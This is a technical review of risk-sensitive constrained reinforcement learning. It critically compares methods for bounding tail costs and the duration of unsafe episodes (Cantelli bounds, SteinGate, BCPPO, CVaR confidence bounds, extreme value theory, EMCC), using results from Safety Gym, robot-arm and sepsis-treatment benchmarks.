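**Cantelli.** Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity lies far above its mean, whatever its distribution. It guarantees that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed $d$ if

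$$\mathbb{E}[C]+\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\sigma(C)\le d,$$

where $\sigma(C)$ is the standard deviation of episode cost. By the bound given earlier, the left side is also the highest CVaR possible for that mean and standard deviation, so a policy that meets this condition is tail-safe as well. At $\alpha=0.02$ the margin is seven standard deviations.

The algorithm splits the squared episode cost across steps by assigning each step $c_t^2+2y_tc_t$, where $y_t$ is the total cost before that step. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and safe steps have none, successive unsafe steps are assigned 1, 3, 5 and so on, which add up to the square of the number of unsafe steps. The state must include $y_t$ for this to work, which also gives the policy the memory of past costs that WCSAC lacks.

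Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how much each update can violate the constraint. The bound grows without limit as the cost discount factor approaches 1. Their experiments use undiscounted costs, so the bound gives no finite guarantee for them.

Each method was trained 30 times with a 2% limit on the violation rate. On the study's version of PointGoal, with a cost limit of 100, the method based on Cantelli's inequality averaged a violation rate of 1.1%, and 87% of its runs met the 2% limit. A CVaR-based competitor was equally reliable there and earned more reward, 6.4 compared with 4.0. On a battery-limited walking task, every Cantelli run met the 2% limit and none of the competitor's runs did. On both tasks, all the Cantelli runs narrowly missed the stricter condition that the algorithm tries to enforce. The runs that met the 2% limit did so because the bound from Cantelli's inequality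 is so loose. A Gaussian estimate would not have been an adequate substitute, since it understated the violation rate on the walking task by a factor of about two million.

The estimate remains stable at small $\alpha$ only if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have some cost. The policy in the table incurs no cost in 90% of batches of 100 episodes, and the estimated mean and variance are then both zero. The method rejects that policy only after the rare event has occurred in a batch.

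In **SteinGate**, the designer specifies a reference distribution of episode costs, including how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may go over budget, and how costs should be distributed in between. SteinGate measures how far recent episodes depart from this reference with a kernelised Stein discrepancy, a distance that needs only samples from the policy and the slope of the reference's log density. It adds a multiple of that distance to the reference's own risk score. If the sum is within a chosen limit, the next update optimises reward; otherwise, it only reduces cost.

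Before making the comparison, SteinGate caps every cost at the budget, so an episode that exceeds the budget counts the same whether its cost is 26 or 1,000. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the next policy's risk score stays within the limit with high probability, provided that policy changes are small and the multiple is large enough. The guarantee covers the chosen score but doesn't limit how severe violations can be.

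In the final fifth of training on PointGoal, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes stayed within a cost budget of 25, compared with 25.8% for CPO and 56.3% for Sauté RL. Its return in those episodes was 9.8, about half of CPO's. A method based on extreme value theory kept 98.8% of episodes within budget, but its return was only 3.7. SteinGate clearly reduced the frequency of violations, but its CVaR could still be high. If the other 1.3% of episodes had a cost of 1,000 each, CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ would be at least 130.

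Chemingui and colleagues also report safe behaviour with as few as eight episodes per update. Eight episodes provide little information about rare violations, since a policy that exceeds the budget in 5% of episodes has a 66% chance of producing eight without a violation. With batches that small, the test depends mainly on how costs are distributed below the budget.

**BCPPO** keeps PPO with an adaptive weight on mean cost and trains five cost critics on different random selections of the data. Its penalty comes from Bachelier's option-pricing formula, but the mean-cost terms cancel, leaving a constant times the standard deviation of the critics' predictions. Hou and colleagues state that this is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee. If all five critics correctly predict the mean cost of an action with uncertain cost, they agree, so the penalty is zero however bad the worst outcome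 is.

The penalty also applies only while the weight on mean cost is positive. The erratic policy's mean cost is within budget, so the weight falls to zero and the penalty disappears. Even when active, the penalty adds only about 0.2% of the critics' standard deviation to the cost signal with the default settings.

Hou and colleagues ran seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs each. No competitor had both a higher mean return and a lower mean CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This is a modest claim, since a method can satisfy it with the highest return and a poor tail, or with the lowest CVaR and a poor return. The costs were also artificial. Each action incurred a small cost, with an occasional spike when the robot's sensor readings were unusually large.

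## Measuring the tail and bringing it within budget

A designer can test whether a finished policy is tail-safe by running it for many complete episodes and averaging the worst ones. With 100 test episodes, the CVaR estimate at $\alpha=0.1$ depends on only the worst ten, and an event that occurs in one of every thousand episodes has about a 90% chance ($0.999^{100}$) of not appearing at all.

The earlier policy, which has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and zero otherwise, has a true CVaR of 10. A test of 100 episodes gives an estimate of 0 about 90% of the time and 100 or more the rest of the time. The policy is within a budget of 25, but about one test in ten would put it at four or more times that budget.

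### How many episodes a test needs

If an event has probability $p$ in each episode, $n$ independent episodes all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand event, the designer therefore needs about 3,000 episodes. In Safety Gym that is three million steps, more than some studies use to train the policy.

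Conversely, if $n$ episodes contain no such event, the designer can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about $3/n$. After 100 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be about 3%. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives a general version that also covers tests with some failures. If four episodes out of 100 exceed the budget, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 9%. With five, the bound is just over 10%, which is too high to support a chance constraint at $\alpha=0.1$.

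These bounds hold for any distribution of costs. They do assume that the episodes are independent and that the simulator matches the real robot.

### Confidence bounds for CVaR

CVaR is harder to bound than VaR because a single unobserved episode can change it by any amount if its cost is high enough. An upper bound on CVaR therefore needs a known maximum cost or an assumption about the tail, while one on VaR needs neither, as *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) also notes. This requirement is easy to overlook. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a widely applicable upper bound and stated that it did not depend on the maximum possible cost. Thomas (2020) corrected this claim in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* and credited Vincent with finding the error.

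If each step costs at most 1, a 1,000-step episode costs at most 1,000. Vincent and colleagues use such a cap to write the same bound in a simpler form. In effect, it moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the lowest observed costs to the cap and then takes the CVaR of the result, with

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. At 95% confidence, 100 episodes give $\varepsilon=0.122$. That is more than the whole worst tenth, so the bound is 1,000 whatever the test found. The observed costs start to matter only at 150 episodes. After 1,000 episodes with no cost at all, the bound is still 387, and it would take about 240,000 such episodes to bring it down to 25.

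The $3/p$ rule gives a much tighter bound when all 1,200 test episodes have zero cost. With 95% confidence, at most 0.25% of all episodes then have any cost. Even if each of those had a cost of 1,000, CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ would be at most $0.0025\times 1000/0.1=25$. The general bound is so loose because it allows the same error $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the distribution, although a test of this size estimates the frequency of rare events much more precisely.

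Smaller tail fractions require more episodes. The margin in Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many episodes for the same margin. In an older bound by Brown, the margin grows only with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so the same reduction would take ten times as many.

A designer who tests many policies and keeps the best needs a stricter test for each. If 20 unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of policies tested keeps that chance to at most 5%.

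Two other papers deal with where the test episodes come from. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) extends Thomas and Learned-Miller's result to samples from a different distribution, such as those from an imperfect simulator, provided the designer can bound how far it is from the true one. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, train the agent further on states that a lenient estimate of the safe region includes but a strict one excludes. Their guarantee still assumes that training episodes are representative of deployment.

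### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics developed for problems such as floods, can estimate a tail that contains few observations. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2019) uses it to estimate CVaR because the average of the worst samples varies widely when $\alpha$ is very small. The paper's estimator outperformed the sample average for some distributions.

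The method picks a threshold $u$ and fits a curve to the amounts by which costs exceed it. For a broad class of distributions, these excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as $u$ rises. This distribution has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$. A shape of zero means an exponential tail, a positive shape means a heavier one, and a negative shape means that cost has a maximum. For $\xi<1$ and a threshold below VaR, CVaR is then

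$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],\qquad s=\frac{P(C>u)}{\alpha},$$

with $\ln s$ in place of the last fraction when $\xi=0$.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 test episodes have costs above 50, exceeding it by 20 on average, and the designer wants CVaR at $\alpha=0.001$. A sample average would rest on one episode, while the formula uses all 100. With $s=100$, it gives about 162 if $\xi=0$, but about 269 if $\xi=0.3$ and the average excess is the same. The result depends heavily on $\xi$, which is hard to estimate from 100 values.

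A high threshold leaves few excesses to fit, while a low one includes ordinary episodes that don't follow the tail's pattern, which biases the estimate. A designer can't choose the threshold by hand at every training update, so *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) selects it automatically with a series of goodness-of-fit tests. That method estimates the effect of each policy parameter separately, which is impractical for a neural network. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) instead fits the generalized Pareto distribution to the tail of a critic's predictions.

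Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, adapted the policy-gradient version to neural networks. Their agent trades a stock to offset losses on an option, in a simulated market with rare upward jumps. They trained one policy on the extreme-value estimate of CVaR at $\alpha=0.001$ and another on the sample average. On 100,000 ordinary test paths, the two performed almost the same, with a mean loss of −1.31 each and maximum losses of 49 and 50. On 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of market outcomes with the highest option payoff, the extreme-value policy had a mean loss of 10.0 and a maximum of 84, compared with 17.5 and 114 for the sample-average policy.

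This is encouraging, but the cause is uncertain. Both policies were trained to minimise CVaR, and their CVaR on validation data was similar after about 20 of the 50 training epochs. The advantage on extreme paths also persisted when training data grew from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. If a shortage of tail data were the whole explanation, more data should have narrowed it.

Extrapolation assumes that the unseen tail follows the same pattern as the observed tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but 0.15% have many. A test set of 96 layouts contains one of these only about 13% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three. The paper extends a straight line through the highest test scores, a method from *Forecasting Rare Language Model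 Behaviors* (2025). When the test set has no traps, the line is fitted only to trap-free layouts and underestimates harm.

Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training the agent itself to make the forecast accurate, which cut the squared error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training for higher return cut it by a factor of 15, although the new method did better once they also calibrated both forecasts.

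A robot in Safety Gym could have the same problem if it normally clips hazards for a few steps but gets stuck in one for a whole episode once in 1,000 runs. The clipping costs would provide no information about the stuck episodes, and a good statistical fit to 100 test episodes would not reveal the danger.

### Tail costs of five standard algorithms

One hundred episodes are too few to certify safety, but they can expose a policy that fails by a wide margin. Tetteh and Fleming ran this test on five algorithms that limit mean cost, including two not yet described in this report. TRPO-Lagrangian adds an adaptive safety weight to an older relative of PPO, and FOCOPS works out the best nearby policy within the constraint and then fits the neural network to it. The cost budget was 25, and each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps on a fresh map. The robot took the policy's mean action instead of sampling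 one at random. Tetteh and Fleming calculated the worst-tenth cost for each training run and then averaged the results across runs.

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
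| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Ten episodes per run is a small sample, but sampling error can't plausibly explain excesses this large.

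Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the cost limit on average but exceeded it in the tail. Its mean cost was 19 and the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139, so the other 90% averaged less than 6. Its return of 2.9 suggests that the robot rarely completed the task. In the other eight rows, the mean cost also exceeded the limit, mostly by a factor of two or more. The algorithms in those rows failed to enforce the constraint they were given, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong constraint.

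### Four kinds of stricter constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then asked whether a stronger constraint would fix the tail. They collected 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, from four families of method:

- Feasibility gating trains a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. In states that look safe, the policy maximises reward, and elsewhere it minimises the predicted violation.
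- Budget as state follows Sauté RL. The policy sees how much of its budget remains, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget runs out.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian keeps an ordinary mean-cost critic but sets the safety weight from recent episodes, using either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- A quantile critic predicts the distribution of future cost for each action, and the policy update penalises the upper part of it. The CVaR of recent episodes sets the weight.

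All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost rose, return fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often increased. On PointButton1, it stayed between 200 and 420 for the two families tested there. Methods with a safety weight kept a high return only when the weight was close to zero, and their mean cost was then far over budget.

These runs cover many settings, but each setting has only one training seed. Only 16 constrained PointGoal1 runs and one unconstrained reference had the full set of test episodes. The tail-driven Lagrangian also had a very noisy signal, because it used the worst tenth of the last ten episodes, which is a single episode. The result is strong evidence that these implementations don't work on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the underlying ideas can't work.

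Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing hazards would also discourage progress. They did not test this.

### OQ-SAC and the speed-limit tasks

OQ-SAC adapts ORAC. It trains three reward critics and three cost critics, and its policy update penalises the mean of the highest quarter of predicted costs. While collecting data, it shifts each action optimistically, much as ORAC does. It also draws a quarter of each critic's training batch from the tenth of stored steps with the highest costs.

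Its safety weight is fixed. Tetteh and Fleming chose values of 20 to 30 for running robots and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, because the rewards are on very different scales. In a single run on the four-legged Ant, an adaptive weight ended with a return of −628, compared with an average of 2,656 for the fixed weight. But training with a fixed weight doesn't use the budget of 25, so the designer has to find a suitable penalty by trial and error, which constrained reinforcement learning was meant to avoid.

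The OQ-SAC experiments used four running tasks, where a step costs 1 if the robot exceeds a speed limit. A method counted as safe only if every training run was tail-safe.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | Gaussian WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
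| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

*Return / worst-tenth cost, averaged over three runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.*

OQ-SAC was safe in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the other run had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was safe on Ant and Walker2d, although it limits only the mean cost, and it earned more reward than OQ-SAC on Ant. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe run on every task.

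The large tails on HalfCheetah and Hopper are weak evidence for tail criteria because SAC-Lagrangian had already failed its own constraint, with a mean cost of 308 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper. In an ablation, Tetteh and Fleming changed OQ-SAC to penalise only mean cost, and it was still tail-safe in every run on both tasks. Its return was 2,948 on HalfCheetah and 1,246 on Hopper, compared with 2,868 and 877 for the full method, although the full method trained for half as long on HalfCheetah. Every run was also tail-safe when they removed the exploratory nudge instead. They didn't remove both at once or vary how the weight was set, so a well-chosen fixed penalty may explain most of the tail safety.

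Gaussian WCSAC was safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on Hopper or Walker2d. On Ant its return was negative, so it stayed safe without doing the task. This version used a fixed safety weight of 5 on every task, whereas the original raises the weight when predicted tail cost is over the limit, so this is not a fair test of the full algorithm. Its failure on Hopper, where results varied widely between runs, may reflect a penalty that was too small.

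A tail cost of 0 on HalfCheetah is good evidence of safety but doesn't guarantee it. By the $3/n$ rule, 100 clean episodes from one policy are consistent with up to 3% of episodes having some cost. If 3% of episodes were unsafe at every step, CVaR would be about 300.

OQ-SAC and the two Lagrangian methods all failed on four navigation tasks, with tail costs from 76 to 475 and returns no higher than 7. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204, while SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. Both were safe on average but unsafe in the tail, and neither earned any return.

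### When can the tail be controlled?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy often produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and in 199 of 200 on Walker2d, and the safe episodes in both had a median return above 2,900. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but these made up only 7% of test episodes.

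The proposed sign of a controllable tail mostly restates that the tail has been controlled. If CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is within budget, at least 90% of episodes must be too. If the policy also has a high return, most of that return will normally come from safe episodes. To predict success, a designer would need to measure something about the task before training a safe policy.

Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern only as an association and note that it coincides with the type of task. In their tests, at least one method controlled the tail on every running task, and none did on any navigation task. The tasks differ in several ways that could matter. A running robot controls its speed at every step and can avoid cost by slowing down a little. A navigating robot faces a new map each time, and the direct route to the goal may cross a hazard.

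To separate these factors, they changed the number of hazards on PointGoal1 and kept everything else the same:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

More hazards generally meant a worse tail, but each row is a single training run and the second row breaks the pattern. With one hazard, the policy wasn't tail-safe even though nine in ten episodes were safe and the average return was high, at 28.

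The safety weight was 0.06 throughout. On the eight-hazard map, this made the penalty for an unsafe step about twice the average reward per step, compared with about nine times on HalfCheetah. With a single hazard to avoid, a larger weight might have brought the tail within budget with little loss of return. Tetteh and Fleming didn't run that experiment, which would show whether navigation itself is the obstacle.

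### A better result on the same task

In 2023, Yang and colleagues did bring cost within a budget of 25 on PointGoal. Their quantile critic at $\alpha=0.5$ reached a worst-half cost of 22.6 with a return of 9.2. The two studies differ in many respects:

| | Yang and colleagues | Tetteh and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Tail fraction in the test | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Training steps | 4.5 million | 1 million |
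| Software | Original Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium |
| Cost of a step with two violations | 1 | 2 |
| Training runs | 10 | 1 to 4 |
| Test episodes | 1,000, pooled | 100 per run, averaged by run |

The different tail fractions may explain part of the gap, since a worst-half limit is much weaker than a worst-tenth limit, but they can't explain all of it. Yang and colleagues' policy had a mean cost of 20.8. Given the published worst-half figure, the better half of its episodes averaged 19.0, and every episode in the worse half cost at least that much. The worst tenth therefore averaged at most about 37, which is over the budget but far below the 110 to 229 that Tetteh and Fleming measured. This bound relies on the published worst-half figure, which looks suspiciously low.

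Pooling the runs can't explain the gap either. The mean cost of the worst tenth of a pooled set is at least as high as the average of the mean costs of each run's worst tenth, so pooling could only have made Yang and colleagues' results look worse.

PPO-Lagrangian is a cleaner comparison because both studies ran it with the same limit on mean cost. Yang and colleagues report a return of 17.8 at a mean cost of 24.5, while Tetteh and Fleming report 10.2 at a mean cost of 55. The choice of tail criterion does not explain this difference. Training length probably contributes, since PPO discards old data and one million steps is only 1,000 episodes. The two studies also used different versions of the benchmark software, which may matter.

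Tetteh and Fleming tested their WCSAC baseline, which used the Gaussian critic, only on the running tasks. The quantile family in their PointGoal1 study most closely matches the WCSAC version that succeeded in 2023, but it set its weight differently and aimed at a stricter tail. Training the 2023 version for 4.5 million steps in Safety-Gymnasium and measuring its worst tenth would show how much of the disagreement comes from the shorter training.

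## When and for how long harm occurs within an episode

Suppose two robots each spend 25 steps of every 1,000-step episode in hazards. One enters a hazard for a single step every 40 steps, and the other stays in one hazard for 25 consecutive steps. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, both have a cost of 25 in every episode, so the mean is 25, as are VaR and CVaR at every tail fraction. With a budget of 25, both pass Tetteh and Fleming's test for tail safety.

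Reordering the steps of an episode doesn't change its total cost, so no limit on the distribution of total cost can distinguish the two robots. Lowering $\alpha$ changes only which episodes CVaR averages over.

The order of costs within an episode doesn't matter for energy use, which *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) gives as a suitable case for a limit on whole-episode cost. Order does matter for heat in a motor. Twenty-five overloaded steps in a row may burn the motor out, but it may never get hot if it has 39 steps to cool after each overloaded one.

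### Discounting and late harm

Discounted cost does differ between the two robots, but for the wrong reason. At $\gamma=0.99$, a 25-step run that begins now has a discounted cost of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{24}0.99^t=\frac{1-0.99^{25}}{0.01}\approx 22.2.$$

If the same run begins 500 steps later, each of its terms shrinks by a factor of $0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066$, and the run counts for only about 0.15. The 25 isolated steps, spread evenly from the start of the episode, count for about 3.0. The run therefore counts about seven times as much as the isolated steps if it comes first, but only about a twentieth as much if it comes halfway through. Discounting weights harm by how soon it occurs and does not measure how long it lasts.

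Discounting matters when an early action makes late harm unavoidable. When the robot takes that action, the predicted cost is only 0.15. The prediction rises to about 8 when the harm is 100 steps away, but by then the robot may be unable to avoid it. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would increase the predicted cost at the early action from 0.15 to 15, but the critic would then have to predict costs over roughly 1,000 steps instead of 100.

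WCSAC averages over states from the whole episode, which removes most of this dependence on timing but again makes the two robots look much the same.

### The longest run of unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of duration and use it to compare algorithms, including WCSAC. They call it expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Let $D$ be the batch of episodes that an algorithm collects before its next update. For each episode $i$ in the batch, let $L_i$ be the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and $T_i$ the length of the episode. Then

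$$\mathrm{MCC}(D)=\max_{i\in D}\frac{L_i}{T_i},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MCC}(D)\big].$$

The expectation averages over the batches collected during training. Eckel and colleagues compute it separately for each third of training, so that safe behavior late in training can't mask dangerous behavior early on. They also define a CVaR version that averages only the batches with the highest values.

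The test environment, Circle2D, is a flat map with a circular cost region. The robot starts on the right and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of the circle. The best safe position is in a corridor on the far side. At level 3, cutouts in the near side of the circle create safe but less rewarding positions where a cautious robot can get stuck. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5.

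| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | WCSAC, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate over all of training | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EMCC, first third | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mean cost of final policy | 8.28 | 0.01 |
| Worst-half cost of final policy | 12.00 | 0.01 |

*Averages over three training runs.*

CPO and WCSAC had the same share of unsafe steps during training. In the last third of training, though, WCSAC's EMCC of 0.50 corresponds to 25 consecutive unsafe steps in a full-length episode, and CPO's 0.20 to ten. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. Yet WCSAC's final policy had almost no cost, while CPO's was well over the limit. On a physical robot, WCSAC's long unsafe runs during training could do serious damage. If training takes place in a simulator, the final policy matters more, which favors WCSAC.

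The comparison is biased because EMCC takes a maximum over each batch, and CPO collected ten episodes per batch while WCSAC collected only one. If one in ten of a policy's episodes spends half its time in a hazard and the rest are safe, the policy's EMCC is 0.05 with one episode per batch and about 0.33 with ten, because 65% of ten-episode batches contain at least one bad episode. The bias makes CPO look worse, so it can't explain CPO's lower EMCC on Circle2D.

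On the PointCircle task from Safety-Gymnasium, TRPO-Lagrangian had about half the cost rate of SAC-Lagrangian (0.17 against 0.33) but a much higher EMCC in the last third of training (0.58 against 0.21). Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that cost rate can mislead. But batch size could explain the difference in EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian collected one, and the EMCC figures average the highest tenth of batches. Even if the policies were identical, this would compare roughly the worst 0.5% of episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian with the worst 10% for SAC-Lagrangian.

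WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian both collect one episode at a time, so the bias doesn't affect a comparison between them. On PointGoal, WCSAC's EMCC was 0.47, 0.48 and 0.34 over the three thirds of training, against 0.11, 0.07 and 0.10 for SAC-Lagrangian. In 1,000-step episodes, that means violations lasting several hundred steps rather than about a hundred. WCSAC's final return was also negative, so the robot may have spent much of its time stuck. Three training runs are limited evidence, but they show that an algorithm designed to limit tail cost can still produce very long violations while it learns.

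A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive through the cost region in every episode. The crossing took nine of the 50 steps, so its late EMCC was only about 0.19, although its cost of 9 was nearly twice the limit. Because EMCC measures the longest run of costly steps and not how many episodes contain one, Eckel and colleagues advise reading it together with mean cost.

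Dividing by episode length reveals a high rate of harm in episodes that end early, but it hides how long the harm lasted. If a walking robot falls after ten steps, including eight consecutive unsafe ones, its total cost is low only because the episode ended early, while the ratio of 0.8 shows that most of the episode was unsafe. But an episode with 800 consecutive unsafe steps out of 1,000 has the same ratio.

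### Brief impacts and lasting displacements

Duration is a good measure of harm for some kinds of violation but not others. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It recorded 22,500 simulated episodes of tabletop and kitchen tasks, run at 20 control steps per second, and measured how long each violation lasted.

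| Violation | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 newtons | 1 | 4 |
| Bystander object moved more than 5 mm | 42 | 47 |
| Held object tilted more than 15° | 24 | 57 |

*Median length of the longest violation, in control steps, among episodes with that violation.*

Excessive force typically lasted between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds, while a displaced object stayed out of place for more than two seconds. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the displacement would therefore incur at least ten times the cost of the impact, even if the impact broke something and the displacement came from a single gentle push.

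An object usually stays where the robot pushes it, so how long it is displaced within an episode also depends on when the push happens. A per-step cost would therefore penalize a push at the start of an episode much more than the same push near the end. For this kind of harm, a single cost at the moment of the push, scaled to the distance moved, is better.

Fan and colleagues score severity by how far a violation exceeds the limit, not how long it lasts. Their index rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit, so with a limit of 200 newtons, a force of 300 newtons scores 0.5 and any force of 400 newtons or more scores 1. Each episode receives the score of its worst violation. A model that violates limits less often can still violate them more severely. On the kitchen tasks, $\pi_0$ had the lowest share of successful but unsafe episodes, at 12.3%, but the highest average severity of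 the nine models tested.

Many violation counts also depend on how long a violation must last to be counted. When Fan and colleagues required force to stay above the limit for two consecutive steps, 64% of the tabletop force violations and 30% of those in the kitchen no longer counted. This filter can remove simulator noise, since the simulator computes contact only once per step and its brief peaks are unreliable, but it can also remove real impacts. With the filter, 26–46% of successful kitchen episodes were still unsafe.

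### Duration, peak and accumulated excess

A medical benchmark reports several aspects of harm separately. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, simulate the treatment of sepsis over 96 hours and track lactate, a substance whose level in the blood rises when tissues lack oxygen. Writing $\ell(t)$ for the lactate level and using a safety limit of 4 mmol/L, they compute

$$\text{duration}=\int_0^{96}\mathbf 1\{\ell(t)\ge 4\}\,dt,\qquad \text{peak}=\max_t \ell(t),\qquad \text{excess}=\int_0^{96}\big(\ell(t)-4\big)^+dt.$$

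Two of their SAC policies show why one measure isn't enough. One was specific to each patient and chose its own treatment times, while the other was shared by all patients and followed a fixed schedule. They had almost the same average time above the limit (9.3 and 9.1 hours) and average peak lactate (2.9 mmol/L for both), but the average cumulative excess was 17.3 mmol·h/L for the individual policies and 36.3 mmol·h/L for the shared one.

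That doesn't establish that the shared policy is more harmful, because the standard deviations across the 70 patients were 72 and 189, several times the means. Most patients never crossed the limit of 4, so the average peak can be below it even though the mean time above it was nine hours. A few very ill patients account for most of the excess, so averaging over patients obscures the tail, as averaging over episodes does.

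None of the three measures depends on the order in which harm occurs. Duration is the ordinary total of a cost that is 0 or 1 at each step, and excess is the total of a graded cost. So a single nine-hour spell has the same duration as nine separate one-hour spells.

MedGym also shows that counting steps can be a poor way to measure time. Each policy makes at most 20 treatment decisions, and policies that choose their own times can wait from half an hour to 36 hours between decisions. The constrained algorithms incur a cost only for the patient's state at each decision, so if lactate rises above the limit after one decision and falls back before the next, the violation adds no cost in training. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in evaluation by measuring safety on a common time grid.

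Frequency and severity also need separate limits while a system is in use. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, adjust a controller's safety margin after each prediction error. An earlier method widens the margin by the same amount after a near miss as after a disaster, but theirs widens it more when the error coincides with a severe violation. They prove bounds on the long-run average frequency and severity of violations. Consecutive violations may widen the margin repeatedly, which should help end the run of violations, but the bounds don't limit how long a run can last.

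### Costs that grow with the run

A designer who wants the policy to avoid long runs has to change the quantity that the constraint limits. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, the main options score the two robots as follows:

| Quantity | 25 isolated steps | One run of 25 | Addition to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 25 | 25 | None for a limit on the mean |
| Total of a cost that grows with run length | 25 | 325 | Length of the current run |
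| Longest run | 1 | 25 | Length of the current run and longest run so far |
| Highest cost at any step | 1 | 1 | Highest cost so far |
| Highest cost still to come | 1 | 1 | None |

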